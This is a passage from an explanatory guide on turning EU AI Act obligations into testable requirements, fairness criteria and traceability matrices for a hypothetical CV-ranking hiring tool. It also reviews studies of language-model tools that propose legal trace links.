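The tool classified 820 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, so the company could truthfully advertise 82% accuracy. A program that rejected everyone would be 64% accurate. The tool rejects half of the qualified applicants, which concerns them most, but a reader can't learn this from either accuracy figure. Engineers call the share of qualified applicants the tool lets through "recall" (here 50%) and the share of those it lets through who are qualified "precision" (here 100%). A recruiter with little time will like the high precision, but an applicant would care much more about recall.

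Whether 50% recall is bad depends on the purpose of the cut-off. If the employers had only 180 interview places, no tool could have achieved higher recall, and the team should measure whether the best applicants are at the top of the list. If the cut-off is supposed to separate qualified applicants from unqualified ones, the tool has failed badly. The two purposes need different criteria, so the statement of intended purpose should specify which one applies.

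All these figures also depend on the recruiters' labels. The team can have two recruiters label each CV separately and a third settle any disagreements. If the first two agree on only 85% of CVs, it makes no sense to require the tool to agree with either of them 95% of the time. This much disagreement may also mean that the job description is vague, which is for the employer to fix.

### Using a quality model to find what is missing

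A quality model is a structured list that defines the qualities a product can have. ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard published in 2023, extends the general software quality model to AI systems. It adds qualities such as robustness, transparency, and functional adaptability, which is how well a system learns from new data or from the results of its earlier actions. It also adjusts the general model's definition of correctness, because AI systems usually give some wrong results. The standard separates the qualities of the product from the results of using it, a distinction that also applies to the two oversight tests above.

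Two of its additions, user controllability and intervenability, sound alike. User controllability is about whether a user can intervene in time, while intervenability is about whether an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. The team has covered user controllability, because a recruiter can reverse a suggested rejection, but not intervenability. If a faulty update started ranking every Portuguese applicant last, recruiters could reverse the results one by one, but somebody would also need to be able to stop the ranking. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people overseeing the system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The new requirement might be: "An administrator can suspend ranking for all vacancies within five minutes, and recruiters then see the applications in order of arrival."

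The ISO/IEC 25059 model is less helpful on fairness, which it treats as one of several matters under "societal and ethical risk mitigation". It sets no thresholds for any quality. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal Portail Qualité, lists the standard as under development, presumably because a new edition is coming. The team should therefore note which edition it took its definitions from.

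Part of the difficulty is that, in machine learning, a quality may belong to the data, the model or the whole system, and may need a different measurement than it would in ordinary software. Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) start from this observation in *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, which reports interviews with ten practitioners. In a study published the following year with Gregory Gay, they grouped such qualities into clusters and identified which parts of a system each one applies to.

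For the CV-ranking tool, "fair" could describe the hiring records, the scores or the final invitations, and meeting a fairness criterion at one level doesn't guarantee meeting it at the next. Hiring records with equal numbers of men and women can still produce a model that gives lower scores for career breaks. Even if the tool scores both sexes alike, invitations can be unequal if recruiters reverse 30 rejections of men and 5 of women. So each fairness criterion has to specify the level at which the team measures it.

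### One shortlist, several fairness results

Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the pilot were 600 men and 400 women. Among them, 240 men and 120 women were qualified. The tool shortlisted 120 men and 60 women, all qualified.

| Measure | Men | Women | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 120 of 600 = 20% | 60 of 400 = 15% | Worse for women |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 120 of 240 = 50% | 60 of 120 = 50% | Equal |
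| Share of the shortlisted who are qualified | 120 of 120 = 100% | 60 of 60 = 100% | Equal |
| Share of the rejected who are qualified | 120 of 480 = 25% | 60 of 340 = 18% | Worse for men |

The ratio of the selection rates is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. The tool therefore fails this well-known rule of thumb, even though it gives every qualified applicant the same chance.

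The reason is simple arithmetic. Since no unqualified applicant gets through, for each group

selection rate = share who are qualified × chance of being shortlisted if qualified

The selection rate is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 for men and 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 for women. If the shares of qualified people differ, the selection rates can be equal only when qualified men and women have unequal chances of being shortlisted. To match the men's 20%, the tool would have to shortlist 80 women, or 67% of the qualified women, compared with 50% of the qualified men. Reaching four-fifths of the men's rate would take only 64 women, or 53% of the qualified women. If the employers had only 180 interview places, equal rates would mean shortlisting 108 men and 72 women, or 45% of the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women.

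A requirement to equalise qualified applicants' chances of selection is only as good as the judgement of who is qualified. Suppose the job descriptions demanded five years of uninterrupted employment, which the work didn't need. Suppose also that without this condition another 40 women would have counted as qualified, and no more men. Then 160 women were qualified, their chance was 60 in 160, or 37.5%, and the tool was treating them worse than qualified men. Comparing the selection rates of all applicants would have shown a possible problem here, but those rates can also differ when the tool has done nothing wrong.

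### Who should choose the measure

The word "non-discrimination" doesn't settle this. Under the EU rules on indirect discrimination, selection rates help show whether a criterion disadvantages a group, and the qualifications the job really needs help show whether the employer can justify the criterion. The law sets no general ratio that makes a shortlist lawful. It also limits the remedies. In the *Kalanke* case (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men in fields where women were under-represented. Setting a lower cut-off for women to equalise selection rates could run into the same objection.

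Leaving the choice to a data scientist would be a mistake, because whoever picks the measure decides which applicants bear the errors. The product owner should make the decision and answer for it, after hearing from:

- the lawyer, on what each country's law permits;
- employers, who have to justify the criteria for their own jobs;
- applicants or organisations that represent them, including the groups likely to lose under each option;
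- the data scientist, on what the team can measure with the data it will have.

A standard is unlikely to make this choice for the company. The abstract of DIN's draft on bias, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That wording leaves at least part of the choice to the software company and the employer, and does not mention applicants. There are also reasons not to leave the choice to standards bodies. *Standardised bias?*, an article about their role in the AI Act, discusses the limits of standardisation with respect to feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights.

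For the CV-ranking tool, the team could defensibly use two measures with different consequences. The acceptance criterion sets a maximum gap between groups in qualified applicants' chance of being selected. The team also calculates the ratio of the groups' selection rates. If it is below 0.8, they investigate the job criteria, but the tool doesn't automatically fail. With the pilot's numbers, they would have to ask why 40% of the men but only 30% of the women counted as qualified, and might trace the difference to the condition about uninterrupted employment.

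### How many applicants a fairness test needs

The pilot's gap in selection rates was five percentage points, but another 1,000 applicants would give a somewhat different figure by chance. The usual approximation for a 95% interval, with p for a group's selection rate and n for its size, is

gap ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With 600 men and 400 women, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 9.7 points. So the data point to some gap, but it could be tiny or twice as large as it looks. With 60 men and 40 women and the same rates, the interval runs from about −10 to 20 points, which is compatible with the tool favouring women. With 10,000 applicants, it narrows to between 3.5 and 6.5 points. (The formula treats applicants as independent of each other. Applicants for one vacancy compete for the same places, so the real uncertainty can differ.)

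The ratio is uncertain too. For the 1,000 applicants, a similar calculation gives a 95% interval from about 0.57 to just under 1. The measured ratio of 0.75 is below four-fifths, but the interval includes values above four-fifths, so the tool's long-run ratio may not be below that threshold.

The criterion "There is no statistically significant difference between men and women" is easiest to pass by testing very few people. With 60 men and 40 women, a five-point gap would pass. Even with 1,000 applicants, a true gap of five points would show up as significant only about half the time. It is better to require the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie within a stated margin, because a small sample then makes the test harder to pass.

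This takes a lot of data. The main criterion concerns only qualified applicants, and the pilot had 240 qualified men and 120 qualified women. Their chances were identical, but the interval for the gap extends 11 percentage points in each direction. The team would need about 4,800 applicants in the same proportions to reduce that to five points, and recruiters would have to label all of them. For smaller groups, such as applicants with a particular disability, no realistic pilot will be large enough.

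When data are too thin, the company can pool results from many employers, which no single employer could do, if its contracts and data protection law allow it. It can also rely more on comparing pairs of CVs, because it can create thousands of pairs, though this method would miss a job criterion that keeps women out. If the data are still too thin, the row should read "not established", with the interval next to it.

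### What harmonised standards supply

A team probably won't find these thresholds in a harmonised standard. By early December 2026, only one such standard for high-risk AI systems had been finished, and it covers how a company works.

That standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of policy changes, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. A Commission implementing decision put its reference in the Official Journal, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the publication on 19 October, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) also reports it. The standard covers matters such as governance, documentation and control over the life cycle, so it can help the software company with the organisational parts of its matrix, but it doesn't specify how many qualified applicants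 the company's tool may reject.

The legal benefit also needs checking. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, published by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, links it especially to Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. But in its request to these bodies, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15. The lawyer should read the implementing decision before anyone marks a row as "presumed to comply".

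The most relevant document for acceptance criteria is CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but expressly does not specify acceptable levels. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and has separate steps for setting criteria for single risks and for the overall risk that remains. The difference matters in hiring because one wrong rejection may be a modest harm, but somebody who applies to 30 employers that all use the same tool could suffer the same error 30 times. The draft also has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights. A company that follows the draft will have a documented reason for its figure of 2% or 70%, but will still have to choose the figure.

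Portail Qualité's list from July 2026 shows the standards on the other subjects as all still under development. Most drafts have to pass an enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for enquiry in May. DIN, Germany's standards body, opened the draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to public comment in August.

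| Subject | Document | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026; reference in the Official Journal since October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft of May 2026, submitted for enquiry |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In enquiry from 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
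| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | German edition of the draft dated November 2026 |
| Accuracy | No general draft on the Luxembourg list; prEN 18281 covers computer vision | Under development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft of May 2026, submitted for enquiry |

The accuracy row is the least promising for a tool that reads text. The Luxembourg list does include two more relevant international projects, ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating language systems and ISO/IEC 4213 on measuring performance in tasks such as classification and recommendation, but both were also unfinished in July.

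Drafts can change a lot. EN 18286 itself failed to get the required level of approval in an enquiry that closed in January 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), and was adopted less than six months later. The draft on risk management cites the first part of the trustworthiness framework as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but the version of that part from the same month covers only logging. The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the Commission had been asked to be more open about how these standards are developed.

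The team can still use the drafts, for example to check whether its log records the right events. In the matrix, it should enter the draft's number and date next to the requirement and keep the article of the AI Act as the normative source. The drafts carry a warning that they should not be referred to as European Standards. A technical report on data governance (CEN/CLC/TR 18115) and a technical specification on treating unwanted bias (ISO/IEC TS 12791) are already available. As *Standardised bias?* points out, neither is a standard, so following them brings no presumption of conformity. The high-risk rules apply to the CV-ranking tool from 2 December 2027, about six months after the planned publication of the logging standard. If publication is delayed, the company will have to demonstrate compliance with criteria it wrote itself, so it should keep the reasons for every threshold.

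## Recording trace links and checking for gaps

The traceability matrix links the CV-ranking team's obligations, requirements and acceptance criteria. Separate lists wouldn't show which requirement serves which obligation, or which obligations have no requirement. Much of this work still seems to be done by hand. Among the 15 practitioners whom Lai and colleagues surveyed, the most common ways of handling compliance were reviews based on checklists, tables or wikis and the controlled use of AI, at 40% each. None had automated collecting evidence. A spreadsheet is enough for a small company if it has separate columns for things that people tend to merge.

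### The columns

| Column | What it holds | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source wording | The exact words, with the article, paragraph, point and version date | Nobody can check the team's interpretation against the text |
| Obligation | One duty: who must do what, and when | One tick covers several duties |
| Requirement | What must be true once the tool is in use | Engineers build to the law's vague wording |
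| Acceptance criterion | Measure, threshold, population and test | Two people disagree about whether the tool passed |
| Component | The part of the architecture that does the work or, for an organisational measure, the document or procedure | The requirement has no place in the design |
| Test | The test or check, its date and its result | A planned test looks like a passed one |
| Assumption | Numbers from the assumption register | A fact changes and nobody knows which rows to review |
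| Status | How far the work has got | Rows with a requirement look the same as finished ones |
| Confidence | How sure the team is that meeting the requirement would fulfil the source, and why | A guess about the law looks as settled as a clear duty |
| Owner | One role that answers for the row | Everyone assumes that somebody else is dealing with it |

Status and confidence are easy to confuse. Article 14(3)(a) of the AI Act, on building in oversight measures "when technically feasible", has two plausible readings. The company could build and test its oversight measures under one reading, and its lawyer could then adopt the other. The status would be "test passed", and a single column for both status and confidence would hide the low confidence.

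The test column also has to hold evidence that an engineer wouldn't call a test. Buscemi and colleagues label each verification activity in their mapping of the AI Act as either a test, which measures how a system behaves, or a control, which checks a process, document or safeguard. They also record whether each activity concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. Of the 66 activities in their tables, 53 are controls, including all seven for human oversight. A control is the right evidence for many organisational duties, but a team that copied the human oversight entries would still need to run the experiment with planted CVs.

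### Five rows for the CV-ranking tool

The table's ten columns don't fit on one page, so the same five rows appear in two parts. Assumption A7, that recruiters have the time and authority to disagree with the ranking, is a new entry in the assumption register.

| Row | Source wording | Obligation | Requirement | Acceptance criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | "disregard, override or reverse the output" (AI Act, Art. 14(4)(d)) | The provider must enable overseers to override the output | A recruiter can reverse any suggested rejection before the applicant hears of it | 20 new recruiters complete at least 190 of 200 reversals within 30 seconds, without help |
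| T2 | "automatic recording of events" (Art. 12(1)) | The provider must make the system able to log events | An engineer can reconstruct any rejection from the log | 300 successes in 300 random attempts |
| T3 | "appropriate level of accuracy" (Art. 15(1)) | The provider must achieve that level | Few qualified applicants fall below the cut-off | None: the team has not decided what the cut-off is for |
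| T4 | "necessary competence, training and authority" (Art. 26(2)) | The employer must assign oversight to suitable people and support them | Organisational measure: the employer names trained recruiters who may overrule the ranking | Every pilot customer names them, and their weekly hours for reviews, before first use |
| T5 | "Applicants should not feel judged by a machine they cannot question" (interviews) | None: voluntary commitment | Every rejected applicant can contest the result | A recruiter answers at least 95% of objections before the employer fills the vacancy |

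| Row | Component | Test | Assumption | Status | Confidence | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | Review screen (provisional) | Planned | A1, A7 | Component assigned | High: clear wording | Lead engineer |
| T2 | Decision log (provisional) | Planned | A1 | Component assigned | Medium: the standard on logging is a draft | Lead engineer |
| T3 | None | None | A1 | Requirement written | Low: no agreed meaning of "appropriate" | Product owner |
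| T4 | Instructions for use, customer contract | Document check, planned | A1, A7 | Component assigned | Medium: employers decide on staffing | Head of sales |
| T5 | None | None | A6 | Criterion set | Low: applicants may contest a result and still feel judged | Product owner |

T4 is the employer's duty, so the company cannot fulfil it alone. It still belongs in the matrix because T1 achieves little without it. The head of sales owns the row because salespeople negotiate the contract in which an employer can commit to a number of hours for reviews.

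### Links between several requirements and several obligations

Links between obligations and requirements are usually many-to-many, meaning that one requirement can serve several obligations and one obligation may need several requirements. A spreadsheet with one row per obligation soon repeats the same requirements, and someone will correct one copy and forget the others. It is safer to give every obligation and requirement a permanent number, keep the links in a separate list, and generate the matrix from that list.

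Each link also needs a type. "Satisfies" means meeting the requirement would fulfil the whole obligation if the listed assumptions hold. "Partly satisfies" means the obligation also requires something else. "Conflicts with" means meeting the requirement makes another obligation or requirement harder to meet.

| Requirement | Link type | Obligation | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1, reversal | Satisfies | Art. 14(4)(d), override | The recruiter can reverse every suggested rejection |
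| T1, reversal | Partly satisfies | Art. 14(4)(b), awareness of over-reliance | Recruiters can disagree, but nothing warns them against trusting the score |
| T2, log | Satisfies | Art. 12(1), logging | The tool records the events automatically |
| T2, log | Partly satisfies | Art. 86, explanation | The log holds the score but not the reasons for it |
| T2, log | Conflicts with | GDPR, Art. 5(1)(e), limit on storage | A log that is useful for late discrimination claims keeps personal data for longer |

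Several partial links to an obligation don't necessarily cover it. For example, three requirements might each partly satisfy the duty to keep overseers aware of over-reliance, but all three might concern training, leaving the screen unaddressed. Somebody has to judge whether the requirements are enough together, write down the reason and sign it. Until then, the obligation should count as uncovered. A conflict link should include the number of the decision record in which the team settled the conflict, so that an engineer who later extends a log's retention period, for example, can see who objected last time.

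### Back to the origin and forward to the code

In *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) distinguished two directions of tracing. Pre-requirements traceability runs from a requirement back to its origins, such as a law, an interview or a meeting. Post-requirements traceability runs forward to the design, the code and the tests. In the matrix, the columns to the left of the requirement point back, and the columns for components and tests point forward.

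Their empirical work with more than 100 practitioners attributed most of the problems blamed on poor traceability to weak links from requirements back to their origins. The finding is over thirty years old and predates this kind of AI regulation, but the reason for it still seems plausible. Code and tests survive, while the argument that led to a requirement may exist only in the memory of someone who has since left. Jarke (1998) adds that links to origins record the reasoning behind a requirement and its social and political setting. They show which requirements to reconsider when stakeholders' needs or technical assumptions change.

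A team that works from law needs to record more than the article number, even though the article is public and easy to cite. "Article 15(1)" in a cell does not explain why the company decided that appropriate accuracy means few qualified applicants below the cut-off. The link back should also record who chose this interpretation, when, and what else they considered. For T5, it should lead to the interview notes as well as the sentence summarizing them.

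Links forward have a different weakness, which is that they may not match the code. *ReqToCode* (2026) describes this problem in regulated industries such as cars and medical devices, where engineers must keep these links but their tools don't enforce the match. It proposes generating an identifier in the programming language for each requirement. Developers refer to this identifier in their code, so if someone deletes the requirement, the developers get a warning and later a failed build. Teams can also try to recover lost links with a language model, but *R2Code* (2026) warns that methods that don't check whether a proposed link makes sense can produce false ones. The CV-ranking team has no code to link yet, but it can choose permanent numbers for its requirements now so that developers can use them from the first day.

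### Two checks

With the links recorded, a few lines of code or a spreadsheet filter can find two types of gap.

The check for obligations without requirements lists every applicable obligation that has neither a "satisfies" link nor a signed judgement that several partial links are enough. For the CV-ranking tool, it might list the duty to inform overseers about over-reliance. The team then writes a requirement, assigns the duty to someone else and gives a reason, or records that the obligation doesn't apply and which assumption that depends on.

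A check in the other direction finds requirements without a source. *Model Traceability* (2006) quotes a definition of traceability that includes the degree to which each element of a product establishes its "reason for existing". Suppose the list contains "The tool stores each applicant's home address", with nothing in the source column. An engineer may have added this requirement because the CV reader extracts addresses anyway. Nobody needs the address, it may reveal an applicant's social background, and data protection law requires a reason for keeping it, so the team should delete the requirement. In other cases, a source exists but somebody forgot to enter it. An ordinary product decision, such as offering a dark mode, is also a legitimate source if the entry names the person who made it.

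Neither check detects incorrect links. If somebody links the home address requirement to Article 12 because "logs need data", it disappears from the list of gaps. The checks also miss any obligation that the team failed to extract, so a reviewer has to compare the law, sentence by sentence, with the list of extracted obligations.

### Measuring coverage

Suppose the team has extracted 40 obligations that apply to the CV-ranking tool. It can measure coverage at several levels:

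coverage at a level = obligations that have reached the level ÷ obligations that apply

An obligation reaches a level only if it has reached all the earlier ones.

| Level | Obligations | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a requirement | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| Has a measurable acceptance criterion | 22 of 40 | 55% |
| Has a component | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Has passed its test | 0 of 40 | 0% |

4 obligations have no requirement, 14 have one that nobody can test, 13 have a criterion but no place in the design, and 9 lack only a test result. These groups need work from different people. The lawyer can help with the 4 that have no requirement, but the 13 with no place in the design have to wait for the architecture.

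A product manager could truthfully tell a customer that the mapping "covers 90% of obligations", but the customer would probably think the tool meets 90% of its legal duties, when the team hasn't shown that it meets any. Averaging the four figures gives 42%, which doesn't measure anything. A passed-test figure of 0% is normal before the tool is built. The 55% deserves more attention now, because the team can write many of the missing criteria before it has an architecture.

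Even coverage at a single level is easy to inflate. If the team marks the four obligations without requirements as "not applicable", coverage rises from 36 of 40 to 36 of 36 without anyone adding a requirement. Coverage also depends on how the team counts obligations. Suppose the 40 obligations include all ten norms in Article 10(2), and the four without requirements are among those ten. A team that counted Article 10(2) as one item would have 31 items, each with at least one requirement, and could report 100%. The team should therefore publish the list of obligations with the percentage, including those it excluded and why.

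In *TERE4AI*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues ran an earlier version of their requirements generator on a description of a hospital triage system. It produced 57 requirements and reported 100% coverage of the applicable articles of the Act and all seven HLEG principles. A language model had created the 590 alignments between the Act and the principles, and the paper acknowledges that no expert had validated them. One of the paper's two sample requirements, on bias in datasets, cites Article 10(5), although the duties to examine data for bias and act on it are in Article 10(2). Coverage measured by whole articles would be the same with either citation.

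### Letting a language model propose the links

If requirements already exist without links, someone has to compare each one with each legal provision. *Classifier or Prompt* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to automate this comparison.

Their first method, Kashif, uses a model that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. It proposes a link if the lists for a requirement and a provision are similar enough. The researchers trained and tested it on an existing dataset of 1,891 healthcare software requirements, 243 of which have links to ten provisions of the US health law HIPAA. They left the largest document, which has more than half of the requirements, out of this evaluation. Their other method, RICE_LRT, is a detailed prompt for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The prompt contains the provisions, five worked examples with reasons, and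 an instruction to include a link even if it is unlikely. To test both methods on a more complex law, the researchers built a new dataset of 310 requirements from four software projects and linked them to 26 provisions of the GDPR.

They judged both methods with these measures:

recall = correct links found ÷ all correct links

precision = correct links found ÷ all links proposed

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

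F2 combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall, because an analyst can usually discard a false link more easily than find a missing one.

| Method and dataset | Recall | Precision | F2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kashif, HIPAA | 67% | 49% | 63% |
| Kashif, GDPR | 15% | 10% | 14% |
| RICE_LRT with GPT-4o, GDPR | 84% | 29% | 61% |

Kashif beat the best existing classifier by more than 20 points on HIPAA but found only 15% of the links to the GDPR. The GDPR often describes things in different words than engineers do. Etezadi and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to stop receiving notifications. This relates to the right to withdraw consent but doesn't mention consent. A company buying a tool to trace requirements to the AI Act should ask for results on the AI Act, because good results on another law may not carry over.

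RICE_LRT left an analyst with about 9.5% of the candidate links to read. Excluding the worked examples, the four documents contained 290 requirements and 26 provisions, or 7,540 possible links. The model proposed 708, of which 211 were correct, and missed 40 correct links. Reading 708 links is much less work than reading all 7,540, but to find the missing 40, the analyst would have to search the other 6,832, of which only about one in 170 is correct. This is a serious limitation for a check meant to find gaps. Most of the practitioners surveyed by Lai and colleagues wanted error rates of at most 10% from such tools, but RICE_LRT missed 16% of the correct links, and about 70% of the links it proposed were wrong. Newer models may well do better.

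Some of the "wrong" proposals are a matter of judgement, since two of the researchers decided which links were correct. For example, they linked the requirement that a password database should open only with a key file to security, and GPT-4o added confidentiality and the right of access. Confidentiality seems reasonable, but the right of access looks like a confusion, because the GDPR gives people a right to see data about themselves, which has little to do with unlocking a file. Etezadi and colleagues think that such links can still be useful to an analyst.

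The prompt also told the model to choose at least one provision for every requirement. This helps recall, but it makes the method a poor way to find requirements that have no matching provision. The correct links are more useful for finding provisions that have no matching requirement. Ten of the 26 provisions, including the right to object, had no link to any requirement in the four documents. Some may not have applied to those projects, but a lawyer should see these ten first.

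### The TERE4AI evaluation

TERE4AI generates requirements from the law with the citation already attached, so users don't have to search for links. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues evaluated its current version in November 2026.

1. A script splits the AI Act into articles, paragraphs and points. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, extracts single norms from 30 articles and annexes and aligns them with the HLEG principles. Another company's model, Claude Opus 5.5, accepts or rejects the results.
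2. The tool reads a project's documentation and proposes values for 44 facts. It keeps a fact only if it can find the supporting quotation in the text.
3. A person can correct the facts, and a script then applies fixed rules to decide the risk level.
4. GPT-6 Astra writes requirements for each applicable article, and Claude Opus 5.5 checks them against the norms they cite. Each requirement takes over the HLEG principles that the tool has aligned with those norms.

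Of 128 public software projects, ten met the researchers' criteria, and the researchers ran the tool on two of them. One was the open-source résumé-ranking tool. The other outlines organs in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. The tool generated 126 requirements for the first and 124 for the second. The researchers randomly sampled 37 requirements from Articles 9 to 15, with up to three per article for each system. Five AI ethics experts at universities in Brazil and Finland rated each one against the wording it cited.

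| Question | Requirements that most experts rated highly | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it correct? | 37 of 37 | −0.13 |
| Is it complete? | 37 of 37 | −0.12 |
| Is it clear? | 35 of 37 | 0.16 |
| Is it specific to this system? | 36 of 37 | 0.15 |

As with the pipeline that extracts obligations from the AI Act, alpha can be near zero even when raters often agree. On each question, any two of the five experts agreed on whether a requirement rated high or low more than 90% of the time. But almost every score was a 4 or a 5, and one expert gave all 37 requirements a 5 for correctness while two others mostly gave 4s. The ratings therefore can't show which requirements are better. A sixth expert rated only part of the sample, and the researchers reported those scores separately. This expert found the requirements much less clear, rating 9 of 17 below 4.

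TERE4AI had few facts on which to base its requirements. Most experts judged every fact it proposed to be right, but 38 of the 44 facts stayed unknown for the résumé-ranking tool and 39 for the scan tool. All five experts agreed that the résumé-ranking tool was high-risk. For the scan tool, three agreed with TERE4AI's "high-risk" classification, one considered the system prohibited and one could not tell. Two experts commented that the documentation alone did not support the rule on biometric categorisation that had decided TERE4AI's classification. The researchers had chosen this system partly because its classification was contestable. If the system were prohibited, all 124 of its requirements would be useless, however well written.

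For 36 of the 37 requirements, a majority of the experts accepted every HLEG principle shown. The exception was a requirement on information for deployers that the tool had linked to societal and environmental well-being. At least one expert rejected that principle both times it appeared in the sample. In one of those cases, the link came from only one of the 18 norms the requirement cited, so a longer list of citations can add weak links as well as good ones. The researchers suggest first checking principles that come from a single norm, since the experts rejected none that came from two or more.

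Claude Opus 5.5 was not useful as a filter. It rejected the requirements for three of the 14 combinations of article and system in the sample, but the experts rated all nine sampled requirements from those three combinations highly. When it rated the 37 requirements using the experts' guideline, it agreed with the majority of experts no more often than a program that approved every requirement would have.

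Five of the 18 requirements sampled for the résumé-ranking tool name Python files. TERE4AI reads only documentation and none of the experts opened the files, so nobody checked whether the code meets those requirements. Listing the files in the component column of a matrix would still raise coverage at that level.

The high ratings are evidence that the requirements follow the cited wording and fit the system as described, which makes the requirements a good first draft. The ratings are not evidence that the cited law applies, because the experts were not lawyers. They also do not show that the list is complete. The experts scored each requirement separately, so if the tool had left out half of the obligations, the remaining requirements could have scored just as well. The study also did not compare the tool with an ordinary language model used alone. In *Trustworthy Requirements Generation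 for EU AI Act Compliance*, Siqueira de Cerqueira had planned both that comparison and a review by legal and compliance experts, and expected that such experts might be hard to recruit.

The CV-ranking company has the same shortage, so its lawyer should start with the rows marked as low confidence, the obligations marked "not applicable", and the sentences of the law that have no entry. Rereading well-worded requirements with clear citations would probably find few problems.

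## What a preliminary alignment cannot settle

Some rows in the CV-ranking team's matrix will stay open however carefully the lawyer rereads them, because the team doesn't know who will buy the tool, has built nothing it can test, and is working from laws whose key words no court has interpreted for a product like this. In the relation K, S ⊢ R, domain assumptions (K) and a specification (S) together have to guarantee a requirement (R). Each part calls for different work when it is missing, so the relation is more useful for deciding what to do about these rows than marking them all "provisional".

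Buscemi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty about the AI Act: what an obligation means in context, how to carry it out in different organisations, and what the standards, guidance and assessment bodies still to come will look like. Uncertainty about meaning and future standards leaves R unsettled, while uncertainty about how to carry out an obligation mostly concerns K and S.

### Gaps in K, S and R

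| Part | What is missing | Example from the CV-ranking tool | What would close the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | The deployers | A shop chain might have store managers review rejections between customers | Evidence from each employer; every new customer reopens the question |
| K | The users | Recruiters may read a score of 62 as a grade, when it only ranks applicants for one vacancy | Evidence from trials with recruiters |
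| K | The data | Employers may have deleted the CVs of people they rejected, so a model could learn only from those they hired | Evidence from one customer's records |
| S | A component | Employers may have to explain a rejection, and neither sketch has a part that stores the reasons for a score | Design work |
| S | The model's behaviour | A learned model may mark down career breaks | Evidence from tests, for that version and for applicants like those in the test |
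| R | The meaning of a legal term | People must be able to oversee the tool "effectively", and 18 seconds per CV may not be enough | An interpretation by an authority or a court |
| R | Stable rules | The final standard on logging may require events that the draft leaves out | Publication, until the next amendment |
| R | The views of affected people | Applicants who have been ill may not want a written reason that mentions a gap in employment | Evidence from interviews, then a decision by the product owner |
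| R | A general answer | A job criterion excludes more women than men, and the employer may or may not be able to justify it | Nothing in advance; somebody has to decide for each job |

The team can make progress on most of these questions before settling them, because it can work out what follows from K without knowing whether K is true. For example, engineers can already examine the claim "If recruiters spend three minutes on each CV, the review screen is enough" while the head of sales finds out how long recruiters really have.

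If S is missing, the team can use K and R to work out what any design would have to do. An applicant may ask for reasons months after a rejection, when the company has already replaced the model. So any architecture the team chooses has to store the reasons at the time of scoring.

An unsettled R is harder, but sometimes the team can avoid choosing between two readings. Suppose the lawyer thinks that "effectively" could mean that a recruiter must read every CV the tool suggests rejecting (R₁), or that reading a random tenth is enough (R₂). Whoever does the former has also done the latter. In symbols,

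if R₁ → R₂ and K, S ⊢ R₁, then K, S ⊢ R₂

so a design that satisfies the stricter reading is safe under both. The price is the extra work. At three minutes per CV, reading 400 takes 20 hours and reading 40 takes two. The trick also fails when the readings pull in opposite directions. If one plausible view of the law requires the employer to delete a log after a year and another requires it to keep the log for two, no retention period satisfies both.

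Evidence can go out of date too. Dutkiewicz, Krack and colleagues (2022), in *Initial analysis of the legal and ethical framework of trusted AI*, point out that the same dataset may fall outside the GDPR at first and come under it later, depending on who holds it and what other data and tools they have. The CV-ranking tool's log contains reference numbers instead of names. An outside auditor might not be able to identify anyone from it until the employer also sends the list of applicants.

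Applicants' views are easy to leave out because a matrix can look complete without them. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), a study of a Danish recruitment agency, notes that researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics for recommender systems, mostly without considering how different stakeholders experience unfairness. A team that picks a metric from the literature therefore can't assume that anyone consulted applicants about it.

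### Norms that resist full specification

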